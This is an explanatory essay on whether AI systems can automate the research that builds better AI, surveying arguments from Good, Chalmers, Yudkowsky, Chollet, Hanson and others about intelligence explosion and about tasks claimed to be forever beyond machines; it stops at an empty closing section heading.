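# Can AI do the work of building better AI, and are there tasks at which it will never surpass humans?

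## What the dispute is about

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical run of ever faster progress in artificial intelligence (AI), in which AI systems design their more capable successors. It would be driven by recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to make better AI systems, which then help to make still better ones. For decades this was speculation, but the leading AI companies now use their best models to help build the next ones. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI*, an account of an expert workshop, that some observers see this as the early stages of recursive self-improvement, while others see it as a mundane improvement in tools, like the move from paper to spreadsheets. They disagree about how much of the work AI systems can take over, whether some of it will always need people, and how the answers would affect the pace of progress.

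### Good's argument

The classic statement comes from the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. The design of machines is one of these activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
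4. There would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided the machine was docile enough. Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote the passage in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*.

The third line follows fairly well from the first two. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is better at design than they are, then it ought to be able to improve on their best work, which is itself. The fourth line needs more. Improvements would have to keep coming, and each could not take so much longer than the last that the series petered out. Good knew that this was open to doubt. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he imagined building a machine with the latent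 intelligence of a small lizard, then at greater expense one with that of a baby, then a baby Newton, which its makers would educate, teach its own construction and ask for a larger and far more economical design. He expected "explosive" development in science at that point, and by "explosive" he meant far faster than had ever occurred before in any science. But he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and said only that the odds were against one. (His guess for when all this would happen was 1978.)

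Good's definition is also broader than his argument needs, because it requires superiority at everything, while the steps that follow rely only on the design of machines. A machine with no talent for diplomacy or poetry would be enough if it could outdo people at making AI. Present-day proponents have narrowed the premise accordingly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at the work, and this workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it further. On some versions of the argument, even a slight advantage over people would be enough to start the loop.

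### The work of making AI

AI research and development (AI R&D) is all the work of making AI systems better, from choosing questions to writing code, running experiments and judging results. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI listed more than sixty tasks that make up this work in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*. The list was modelled on O\*NET, a database that economists use to break about 1,000 American occupations into tasks. O\*NET's entry for computing researchers was too vague to help. Its first task is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software".

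Epoch AI grouped its tasks into six phases. OpenAI has since used these phases, in *Research acceleration* (2026), to classify the work its researchers hand to AI. An imaginary project shows what each phase involves. A company that trains language models (programs that learn from huge quantities of text to produce more text) wants to know whether a new filter that removes poor web pages from the training text would produce a better model.

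- Decide: what to work on and where to put people and computers. A team leader chooses to test the filter this month instead of trying a longer training run.
- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications. A researcher plans to train two small models, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, and picks in advance the tests on which to compare them.
- Build: code and datasets. An engineer writes the filter and applies it to the web pages.
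- Run: training and test runs, and the hardware under them. Someone watching the two runs notices that one has gone wrong after a machine failed, and restarts it from the last saved copy.
- Analyse: experiments and models. The model trained on filtered text scores higher in arithmetic, and the researcher checks whether it is really better or whether the filter happened to favour pages that contain the test's answers.
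- Communicate: findings and decisions. The researcher writes a memo that recommends the filter for the next full-size model.

Building and running are mostly engineering. Deciding, designing and much of the analysis require research judgement, which is skill at choosing what to try, seeing when an approach has failed and knowing what a result shows. AI researchers interviewed by Epoch AI in 2024 thought that AI would take over engineering tasks more easily than generating ideas, and much of the dispute is still about that difference.

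Researchers disagree about what counts as AI R&D. Toner and colleagues include the design and manufacture of better chips, and point out that a laboratory also depends on people who raise money and hire staff. Chan, Winter and colleagues concentrate on software, because a company can use a software improvement almost at once, whereas new hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Epoch AI's list describes how people do the work now, but Epoch AI warns that future AI systems might make progress in completely different ways, for instance without writing memos. Someone who shows that AI cannot do a certain task must therefore also show that AI progress requires it.

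### What "better than humans" can mean

"Better than humans" can mean better than the average practitioner, the best one, or a team with its own tools. Each side might get equal time or equal money, or there might be no limit on either. These choices can change which side does better. For example, in another invented case, the task is to make a training program run faster without changing the model it produces.

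| Who does the task | Speed-up after 8 hours | Cost of those 8 hours | Speed-up with no limit on time or money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average engineer | 10% | $800 | 15% |
| Best engineer | 25% | $1,600 | 35% |
| Team of five with its own tools | 30% | $4,000 | 50% |
| AI system | 20% | $4,000 | 40% |

Suppose also that the AI system reaches 8% if it has to stop at $800 and 12% if it has to stop at $1,600.

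With eight hours each, the AI system beats the average engineer but loses to the best one. At equal cost it loses to everyone, since even the average engineer gets 10% for $800. Without these limits it beats any single engineer but still loses to the team. If the price of computing fell to a tenth, $800 would let the AI system work for sixteen hours, enough to reach at least the 20% it previously reached in eight. It would then beat the average engineer at equal cost without having become more skilful.

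Good compared his machine with the cleverest individual and set no limit on time or money. That standard is too low for an intelligence explosion in one way, because a machine that outdid every engineer at a thousand times the expense would meet it but add very little research. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that a single leading company's computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, but they assume that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as today's systems. The machine's real competition is also a whole staff with its tools, which now include AI systems, rather than a lone engineer. Good's standard is too high in another way, because many cheap machines of average skill might speed up the work considerably.

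A claim that AI surpasses humans therefore means little without a human baseline, which is the measured performance of specified kinds of people on the same task, with the same time and tools. Claims that AI will never surpass humans need to be just as precise. "AI will never beat the best team at equal cost" is much more likely to be true than "AI will never beat an average engineer at any price", and evidence against the second may not count against the first.

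### "Not yet" and "never"

People who say that AI cannot do something may mean only that no present system does it. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that GPT-6, OpenAI's current model, fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. That is good evidence that AI cannot do those tasks yet, but the next model may pass them.

A stronger claim is that this kind of system will not do it, however much its makers develop it. Toner and colleagues observe that present systems cannot accumulate knowledge or skill over time. They rely on their original training data and whatever a user supplies for each task, whereas people learn throughout their lives. Someone who attributes this limit to the basic design will expect it to remain after more training of the same sort, but can consistently believe that a machine with a different design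 would not have it. Good took a similar view of the computers of 1962. He thought that programming techniques alone might not be enough, and that engineers might have to build something with a structure like the brain's.

"Never" takes in every machine that anyone could build. An early example stands at the end of Good's 1962 essay, where an editor added a note in brackets. In some very difficult fields, the editor suggested, human scientists might keep an advantage because they get clues from experiences "not translatable into machine language". (The editor's example of a difficult field was psychical research.)

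Failed tests alone cannot show that AI will never surpass humans at a task. A sceptic would need a reason that applies to any possible machine. The intermediate claim, that one kind of system has permanent limits, is a weaker reason to rule out an intelligence explosion than it may seem, because Chan, Winter and colleagues count wholly new approaches to AI among the advances that automated research might produce. Present systems could conceivably help to design successors that lack their limits.

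### Assistance and automation

Automation of AI R&D, in the strict sense, means that AI systems do the work without a person. Assistance is a lesser degree of automation, in which a person directs and corrects the AI. Epoch AI rates each task on its list from 0 to 5. At 0 AI adds nothing, and at 1 it is an occasional convenience. At 2 it speeds up parts of the task while a person mostly drives and reviews everything. At 3 it does large chunks under close direction. At 4 it completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. It works from end to end with little or no human involvement only at 5. Epoch AI's staff assigned the ratings by their own judgement and call them quite subjective.

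In the filter project, an AI system that writes the filter to a researcher's specification is at about 3. One that is asked to "find out whether this filter helps" and returns a memo for the researcher to check is at 4. To reach 5 across the whole project, it would have to think of the filter, test it and put it into the next model without supervision.

Many writers use the word more loosely. Toner and colleagues call any use of AI that accelerates the work "automated AI R&D", and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to everything from a program that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that do all the work. In that sense a company can truthfully say that it is automating its research while people direct all of it. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", by which it means an assistant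 that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Even the "automated AI researcher" that OpenAI hopes to have by March 2028 would, by the company's description, work under human supervision, though it is unclear how substantial that supervision would be.

The distinction matters less for the start of an explosion than it may seem. Epoch AI notes that, on some definitions, an explosion could begin well before full automation, because AI would already be making researchers substantially faster or more productive. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, similarly criticised a risk report by the AI company Anthropic because its argument did not account for the possibility that AI R&D might accelerate substantially before AI systems did all of it.

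### Who disputes what

Proponents of an explosion expect AI to take over a growing share of the work, with each gain speeding up the next and obstacles being overcome as progress accelerates. The more careful proponents claim less than Good did. Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, argue that an explosion is possible and deserves urgent preparation, and describe the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed. Others expect faster but bounded progress. They may accept that AI will do most or even all of the work but doubt that the gains will compound, either because further improvements become too hard to find or because a bottleneck, some part of the work that has not sped up, limits overall speed. A third group thinks that some of the work will stay human. Some of its members point to tasks they believe AI cannot do.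 Others expect that as machines take over the old tasks, progress will continue to need new kinds of contribution from people.

These positions differ on both how much of the research AI will do and how fast AI will progress. Toner and colleagues describe a possible "fizzle", in which machines do more and more of the research and progress flattens anyway. They also describe a possibility in which people remain central to the work and progress may still be very rapid. Knowing whether AI could do every research task would therefore not be enough to tell whether progress will accelerate dramatically.

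Toner and colleagues also doubt that new data will settle the matter in advance, because each side can explain away the other's evidence. At the time of their July 2025 workshop, AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame the software that connected the models to the computer. When AI systems take over more tasks, those who expect fast progress can see a trend that will extend to the rest, and those who expect slow progress can reply that the automated tasks were unusually easy to specify and check.

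## Why proponents expect AI to become at least slightly better at programming AI

The expectation that AI systems will overtake people at making AI rests on several premises. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the reasoning as a formal argument so that opponents could see which premise they had to deny. He argued that there will be AI, by which he meant a machine at least as intelligent as an average person. He also argued that AI will soon lead to "AI+", a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and that AI+ will soon lead to "AI++", a machine as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. By "soon" he meant within decades, and he made an exception for disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention.

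The claim that machines will overtake people depends on the first two steps, which here need to be true only of AI development.

### Human ability as a limit

Chalmers expects machines to reach human-level intelligence partly because evolution produced human intelligence without planning or understanding. Engineers can plan, so they should be able to produce it much faster. An opponent could reply that evolution needed extraordinary luck, or a history too complex for anyone to repeat.

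In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimated how slowly evolution spreads improvements. If a new gene raises its carriers' reproductive success by a fraction *s* in a population of *N*, it has about a 2*s* chance of spreading through the population, and doing so takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations. A gene with a 3% advantage in a population of 500,000 therefore has a 6% chance of spreading and needs about 875 generations to do it, whereas an engineer can use an equally good idea right away.

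This supports only the claim that machines can match people. To argue that they can do better, Yudkowsky points out that evolution never selected humans for programming. Computers have existed for less than a century, and people write software with brains that evolved for making bows and arrows and outwitting other people. Most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the first species able to program were also about as good at it as anything could be.

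He also argues from human evolution. It took far longer to produce *Homo erectus* than to get from there to *Homo sapiens*, and human brains look much like enlarged chimpanzee brains. Intelligence does not seem to have become drastically harder to improve as it approached our level, so he sees no reason why it would just beyond that level. This is weaker evidence than the point about programming, because the fossil record ends with humans and so can't show how hard further improvement would have been. Yudkowsky also notes that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, which suggests that recent selection for larger brains was not strong.

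Human level could still be special if any mind as general as ours could think anything thinkable, as a fictional theorem in Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* holds. Yudkowsky replies that many people have tried and failed to understand linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. Such a person, if immortal and never bored, could simulate a great mathematician by hand on an endless paper tape and still not understand linear algebra. So two minds can both be general in the theoretical sense and differ enormously in what they can do.

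AI researcher François Chollet has suggested another kind of limit. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell quotes him as comparing greater intelligence to a rounder ball rather than a taller tower. Once the ball is nearly round, further improvement is marginal. Towell thinks this is mostly wrong, but even if Chollet is right, his comparison doesn't establish how close people already are to the limit. The limit would prevent machines from becoming even slightly better than the best human researchers only if it lay almost exactly at their level.

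### Improving the method that worked

Chalmers next considers how people will build the first human-level AI. He calls a method "extendible" if its users can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction, the usual way of making human-level intelligence, is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation, which means copying a brain's workings into a computer, may not be extendible either, because a more exact copy of an ordinary brain would be no more intelligent than the original.

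Programmers can improve almost every program, and the makers of a system that learns from data can improve the learning procedure or train the system for longer. If programming or machine learning produces a machine equal to a person, its makers should soon be able to produce a better one. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, so on this point Chalmers's premise fits the AI that companies build.

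The argument depends mainly on the claim that the winning method will be extendible, since the rest follows from the definition. Chalmers allows that an opponent might object that human minds are at a peak in the space of possible minds, with no easy path to anything higher, or that people's ability to create intelligence happens to run out at human level. He finds neither objection very plausible. The second has some force against systems that learn mainly by imitating human writing, since that writing contains no examples better than the best human work. But a system can also learn from its own attempts if it gets feedback on which ones succeeded.

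### What software can do and brains cannot

An AI system no cleverer than a human programmer would still have advantages because it is software. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon emphasized these advantages in their 2012 survey *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Magnus Vinding quotes their account of recursive self-improvement to dispute it.

The most familiar advantage is speed. Human neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second can involve at most about a hundred successive steps. Yudkowsky calculates that a 2013 computer processor could perform about 10<sup>14</sup> successive steps in a day. But each of these is a tiny operation, and a single thought might need a vast number of them. Yudkowsky concedes that the first advanced AI might already run on so much hardware that it would be hard to speed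 up, and that it might even think more slowly than a person.

Copying may matter more. A human researcher needs many years of schooling, and the best researchers cannot pass on whatever makes them the best, but a company can copy a trained AI system like any other file. If one machine is the best AI researcher in the world, a thousand copies of it can be equally good. A contributor to a discussion on the economics site Econlib observed that copying would bring average ability close to maximum ability.

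Software can also keep exact records of its own work. In the online discussion *draft of muehlhauser and salamon intelligence explosion*, a commenter pointed out that an AI system could save snapshots of itself and replay old inputs to find where its reasoning went wrong. People usually remember their conclusions and forget most of the steps. The commenter thought memory would be especially powerful when combined with copying and editing. An AI system or its makers could change one copy, test it on puzzles with known answers, and discard it if it did worse, which no one can do with a human brain.

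However, being able to edit an AI system does not mean knowing what to change. A current language model consists of billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can read them as a programmer reads code. Developers mostly improve a model by changing how they train it and testing the result. AI systems that took over this work would still have to run experiments, though they could run them on copies of the model.

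### Checking the work

Some sciences would gain little from faster thinkers. Yudkowsky remarks that astronomers who thought twice as fast would mainly be more frustrated about telescope time. Pure mathematics is at the other extreme, because its progress depends almost entirely on thought. As a rough test for fields in between, he suggests that if a laboratory closes at night so that its staff can sleep, its researchers' thinking must limit its progress more than its instruments do.

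Code for building AI is digital, so a machine can write it without hands or a laboratory, and a computer can often check the result. If the task is to make a training program faster, for example, the computer can run the old and new versions on the same data, time them, and test whether the resulting models are equally good, without a person having to look at the failures.

Even an unreliable programmer is valuable when the work can be checked automatically. If an AI system succeeds on only one attempt in fifty, and the attempts are independent, then 200 attempts give it about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98<sup>200</sup>), and the check identifies any that succeed. A human engineer with a much higher success rate per attempt might do worse because she can't make 200 attempts.

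MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) cites the rapid rise of programs that play the board game Go as a case of fast improvement without any AI redesigning itself. AlphaGo Zero began with no human games to imitate and reached a superhuman level after a few days of playing against itself. But the rules of Go determine who has won, so the program could easily get feedback on its play. In another essay, Vinding stresses that such programs learned from this kind of feedback through expensive trial and error, and he doubts that the same approach will reach all human abilities. He adds that those few days of practice depended on decades of hardware development and years of work on algorithms.

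Proponents argue that AI can improve at tasks where results can be checked, and checking is easier in some parts of AI research than in others. A computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster. It takes much longer to learn whether a new training method helps a full-size model, because someone has to train the model, and there may be no test for whether a research question was worth asking. Proponents can therefore reasonably expect machines to overtake people at writing and speeding up code, but their argument gives less reason to expect this for research judgement.

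### Why a slight advantage may be enough

Proponents think a small advantage would matter for two reasons. The first is that any advantage is enough for at least the first step of Good's argument.

The second reason concerns the amount of work, and most of the gain comes from number and speed. Imagine an AI system that does 5% more useful research than a good human researcher for the same amount of thinking. A company runs 10,000 copies, each thinking five times as fast as a person. While they are working, they do as much as

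10,000 × 5 × 1.05 = 52,500 good researchers.

The copies also work around the clock. A year has 8,760 hours and a person might work 2,000 of them, so over a year the copies would do the work of about 230,000 people. Before counting the extra hours, the figure would be 50,000 if the system were exactly as good as a human researcher and 47,500 if it were 5% worse. Going from slightly worse than a person to slightly better therefore changes the total by only about a tenth.

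The moment when AI becomes slightly better matters because a system that falls short on an essential step needs people to do that step. Suppose people still had to choose every experiment, and the company had 500 researchers who could each keep four copies busy. Only 2,000 of the 10,000 copies would have work to do. Once the system could choose experiments as well as the researchers, all 10,000 could work.

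The example assumes that the 5% advantage holds across all of the work, including judgement, and that the company can afford enough computing power for both the copies and their experiments. Faster thinking also doesn't speed up every part of the work. If a project takes a person ten days of thought and ten days of waiting for a training run, a copy would finish the thinking in just under two days but still wait ten days for the run. The project would take about 12 days instead of 20, which makes it 1.7 times as fast rather than five times.

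The example also adds up the copies' work as if none of it overlapped. Copies of one system share the same training, so they may have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. If all 10,000 pursued the same promising idea, the company would gain no more than it would from one fast researcher.

Yudkowsky himself puts little faith in mere numbers. He ranks the number of minds below their size and speed, and those below the quality of their design, and observes that no quantity of chimpanzees could do the intellectual work of one human being. His best-known illustration is a chess game of 1999 in which Garry Kasparov played "the World". More than 50,000 people took part over the internet, with about 5,000 voting on a typical move, and young chess stars coordinated them. They played better than their strongest individual members could have, but Kasparov won. (Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov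 had been reading their discussion forum, and conceded that this weakened the evidence substantially.)

He thinks science has the same problem, because the number of scientists has grown enormously while progress seems to continue at roughly the old pace. He suspects the cause is human institutions and the need to teach every newcomer by speech and writing. AI systems might avoid much of that, because a company could copy a skill from one to another. But he acknowledges that discoveries may instead have to follow one another, which would leave extra researchers with little to do. In that case 10,000 copies would face the same limit as 10,000 people, and the example would greatly exaggerate their value.

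On the other hand, Yudkowsky thinks an explosion might begin before AI reached human level. Natural selection, which has no intelligence, produced humans by searching over perhaps 10<sup>30</sup> to 10<sup>40</sup> organisms. Human engineers try far fewer designs but choose them far better. A machine might fall between the two, with less insight than a computer scientist but the ability to try many more ideas. It might also use each improvement immediately in its next round of search. He also describes the opposite possibility, that a machine could do little to improve AI until it could do computer science as well as people. Until then, human researchers would have to keep improving it. His own guess lies between these extremes, but he says it comes mostly from ignorance.

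### The work of a civilisation

Chollet rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Mind Matters (2018) reports his argument that no human has ever designed an intelligence in one lifetime. He reasons that if billions of human-level minds have failed to do this alone, we should not expect one human-level machine to manage it. Crivello writes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* that Chollet believes most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in our civilisation, and that our surroundings limit us more than our brains do. Chollet expects AI to contribute to progress, but at the linear pace he sees in science generally.

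Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, similarly distinguish intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems with the help of things like technology. A modern engineer is probably no more intelligent by nature than a medieval one, but she has computers, textbooks and colleagues. On this view, a more intelligent machine without better tools might achieve very little.

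The billions of failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because nearly all of those people lived before there were computers and very few of the rest ever tried to design an intelligence. An AI system can also use the published research, programming tools and computers that human researchers use, and its owner can run many copies. Chollet's argument works well against a program that rewrites itself in isolation, but much less well against thousands of AI systems doing research inside a leading laboratory.

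Culture cannot explain everything that people can do, because a civilisation needs brains capable of building it. Yudkowsky suggests that chimpanzees who could pass skills directly from brain to brain would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years. When Chollet complained that proponents treat intelligence as a superpower, MIRI replied in 2017 that a human would seem to a chimpanzee to have one.

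Yudkowsky also thinks that a machine has to beat only the people and tools that produce AI, which are a small part of civilisation. Few people are scientists, and fewer work on AI. Those who do must sleep, spend years in school and relearn much of what their colleagues already know. This seems right, but it doesn't answer Chollet's point about surroundings. If AI progress is limited mostly by computers and experimental results, better researchers will have to wait for them too.

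### Machines already improve machines

Vinding objects that machines have long helped to design their successors without causing an explosion. He borrows an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel uses computers to design its next chips, and those chips make faster computers, which allow better simulations and take over more of the design work for the chips after that. The computers already do calculations that no person could, yet Intel's growth slowed as it became larger. Naam concluded that other forces usually restrain such feedback loops.

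Vinding argues that the ability to design a better machine is spread across a large part of the economy. Designing a chip requires factories, measuring instruments, energy and specialised software as well as engineers. He doubts that human programmers are the main limit on AI progress. Even with a million times as many programmers, he argues, hardware and energy would soon run short, and further progress would again depend on the growth of the whole economy.

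Yudkowsky answers that the human part of these loops has never improved in the same way. People have used the profits of farming, science and computing to buy better tools, but not faster or better brains. Intel's engineers, for example, got better computers but kept the same brains. If AI systems replaced the engineers, each new generation could have better designers as well as better tools.

Intel does differ from an automated AI laboratory in this way, so its history cannot settle the question, but the difference does not show that engineers were the slow part. Vinding could accept that AI will become better than people at programming AI and still expect the effects to be modest. His objection is stronger against the claim that a slight advantage would be enough than against the claim that AI will gain one.

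### More than one kind of intelligence

The writer Kevin Kelly objected in 2017 that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A calculator, for example, beats everyone at arithmetic but can do nothing else. Chollet complained in the interview *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days* that the idea of an intelligence explosion relies on an unstated definition of intelligence.

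Chalmers had anticipated this, and restated his argument without any general notion of intelligence. The restated argument needs only some capacity, which he calls G, that meets two conditions. People must be able to build systems with more G than they have, and having more G must make a system correspondingly better at building systems with G. He suggests programming ability as a candidate. For the argument to apply to something else, such as the ability to do science, that ability has to improve along with G. He regards whether it would as a separate question in each case, and thinks the connection is more plausible for science than for happiness.

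This answers Kelly's general objection, but a narrower version remains, because programming ability is not a single dimension either. A system may write excellent code but choose poor experiments, and getting better at coding doesn't necessarily make it better at choosing experiments. Someone who picks programming as G therefore has to show that programming is the ability that produces better AI, or pick a broader ability and show that machines will surpass people at it.

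Chollet has a more technical argument against general intelligence, based on a "no free lunch" result in mathematics. Roughly, the result is that no method of solving problems beats any other on average across all possible problems. A commenter in the forum thread *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* replied that this matters only if all data are equally likely, which does not seem to be true of our universe. AI research is a small and highly regular part of what is possible, so a method can be better at it while being worse at problems that nobody will ever meet.

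### Many small insights

The economist Robin Hanson disagrees with Yudkowsky for a different reason. The two argued at length in 2008, and MIRI later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Hanson's position fits a view of innovation as the accumulation of many small insights from many places. As Yudkowsky understands it, Hanson's view is that no single agent contributes more than a tiny fraction of progress in computer science, even when the agents are machines. Most of the improvement in any one AI system would come from the rest of the economy, and a firm with a useful discovery would generally earn more by selling it widely than by keeping it to itself.

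Hanson has predicted that machine intelligence could make the world economy double every one to twelve months, but he doubts that one project would race ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky expects the gains from better designs to be large enough for a single project to do that, though he has moved a little in Hanson's direction. Chess programs improved faster once their developers shared code, which he took as a sign that progress spread over many projects was at least conceivable.

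If useful insights are many and small, that weakens the argument that a single genius machine could speed up AI research, but it may strengthen the argument that many AI researchers could. Ten thousand slightly better researchers could look for thousands of small improvements in different places at once. They would struggle more if progress depended on a few deep ideas that had to come in sequence. On Hanson's view, though, other firms would also have AI researchers, and 10,000 copies in one company might be a small part of the total.

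### What the argument leaves to evidence

If every premise holds, AI systems will eventually become better than people at making AI, unless a disaster or a decision prevents it. The argument does not establish when this would happen. Chalmers recorded a 1996 prediction by Yudkowsky, later withdrawn, that the singularity would come by 2021. In 2010, Chalmers himself thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. The argument also does not establish how much the process would cost, or that each generation's advantage would be large enough to keep it going.

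If AI overtakes people because methods can be extended and results checked automatically, it should do so first on engineering tasks with a clear score, and later on open-ended research, where it takes longer to tell whether a judgement was good. Success at the engineering tasks would confirm the easier part of the proponents' case. Steady improvement at open-ended research would be much stronger evidence for the rest, while a long halt there, despite better training and more computing power, would favour the sceptics.

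## Which tasks are said to be beyond AI for ever, and on what grounds

Since the nineteenth century, sceptics have given several reasons why machines could never do certain tasks. They have argued that some tasks are mathematically impossible for machines, that some problems would take too long to compute, that machines cannot originate anything, that some tasks need a body or a skill nobody can put into words, and that some are worth something only when a person does them. Some of these reasons are much stronger than others. Some, if correct, would limit people as much as machines, so they can't show that a task will always be reserved for humans.

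### Mathematical limits

The philosopher J. R. Lucas, in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), used a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel had proved thirty years earlier to argue that no machine can equal a human mind. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). It runs roughly like this:

1. Suppose a machine proves truths of arithmetic by following fixed rules. Call the rules F.
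2. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence of arithmetic, G, that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence".
3. If F is consistent, meaning that it never leads to a contradiction, then F cannot prove G. So G is true.
4. A person can follow this reasoning and see that G is true. The machine cannot prove G, so the person can do something that the machine cannot.

The trouble is in the last step. The person has seen only that *if* F is consistent, G is true, and the machine can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the person has to know that F is consistent. That may be easy to know for a small set of rules, but nobody could know it for rules complicated enough to describe a mathematician or a modern AI system. Experts have misjudged much simpler cases. Gottlob Frege began publishing a logical foundation for arithmetic in 1893 and learned nine years later, from a letter by Bertrand Russell,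 that it contained a contradiction.

Alan Turing had answered the objection before Lucas made it. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he granted that a person might outdo any one machine, but said that nobody could outdo all machines at once, because another machine might prove the sentence that the first could not. He added that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of similar limits. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley later gave an example of such a limit: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone except Lucas can see that it is true and say so without contradicting themselves.

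Turing had also proved, in 1936, that no program can work out for every program whether it will eventually stop. People can't do this either. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Nobody knows whether it would ever stop, because that depends on Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been trying to settle since 1742. A related result, Rice's theorem, rules out a general method for telling from a program's code how it will behave, so neither an AI system nor a human engineer could judge every possible successor by reading its code. But both can test a successor by running it, or keep to designs that they know how to analyse.

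These theorems are the safest "never" claims, and they will presumably hold for any future machine. But they only rule out a method that correctly solves every problem in an infinite range. They don't settle whether people or machines will do better at the problems that come up in practice.

### Problems that take too long

A computer could solve other problems in principle, but it might need billions of years. The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Ten cities allow 181,440 different trips, and twenty allow about 60 million billion. No known method quickly finds the shortest trip for every list. The software engineer Ramez Naam argues that designing intelligence is probably a problem of this sort, in which the difficulty rises much faster than the intelligence achieved.

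Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* collects the replies. Most results about difficulty concern finding a guaranteed best answer in the worst case, while someone planning deliveries needs a good answer in an ordinary case. Programs have found the shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. People can also change the problem, for example by painting lines on a warehouse floor for a robot that sees badly to follow. The owner of an AI can also buy more computers to run it on, which nobody can do for a human brain.

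Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as saying that such limits plausibly apply to brains too. To outdo us, machines would need only imperfect shortcuts that are better than ours. Nathan Myhrvold, former chief technology officer of Microsoft, suggested that people who work on computationally hard problems need never worry about running out of work. Gwern replies that chess and Go are hard in this sense, and machines already beat everyone at both.

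Naam's own arithmetic also gives no reason to expect people to stay ahead. Suppose that the difficulty of designing a machine rises with the square of its intelligence, and that designers at level 1 can build a machine at level 2. That machine can handle twice as much difficulty as its designers, so it can build a successor √2 times as intelligent as itself, at about 2.83. The next reaches 3.36, and the series approaches 4. Every machine in it is at least twice as intelligent as the original designers. The limit may be a reason to doubt that progress would run away, though Gwern objects that Naam holds the supply of computers fixed.

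Some supposed limits are only conjectures. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the output for experts to study, but mentions no outside check. Even a correct disproof would not make every hard problem easy.

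### Originality

Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" but could do whatever we know how to order it to do. Turing replied in 1950 that machines surprised him very often. He thought the objection rested on the mistaken assumption that anyone who knows a fact knows all its consequences at once. A programmer can understand every instruction without knowing what they will lead to. Turing also proposed building machines that learn, and said their teachers would often know little about what was going on inside them.

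Turing made a list of things that people said no machine would ever do. It included being kind, having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, making mistakes and doing "something really new". People seldom gave reasons for these claims, he noted, and he suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and built for narrow purposes. (Nobody now doubts that a machine can make mistakes.)

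Of the tasks said to be beyond AI, the important one for AI research is doing "something really new". Mathematics is a good place to test this claim, because an open problem has no published answer to copy and other people can check a proposed proof. OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* describes an early success. The mathematician Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Most experts believed that arrangements based on a square grid gave essentially the most pairs, but a general-purpose OpenAI model found arrangements that gave more. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a paper explaining it.

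In August 2026 OpenAI released ten more results. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company says that its model produced the mathematical arguments and that its staff helped prepare the manuscripts. Some results were less original than they looked. In Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, experts complained that OpenAI had used earlier mathematicians' ideas without proper credit.

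### The 722 manuscripts and the Riemann hypothesis

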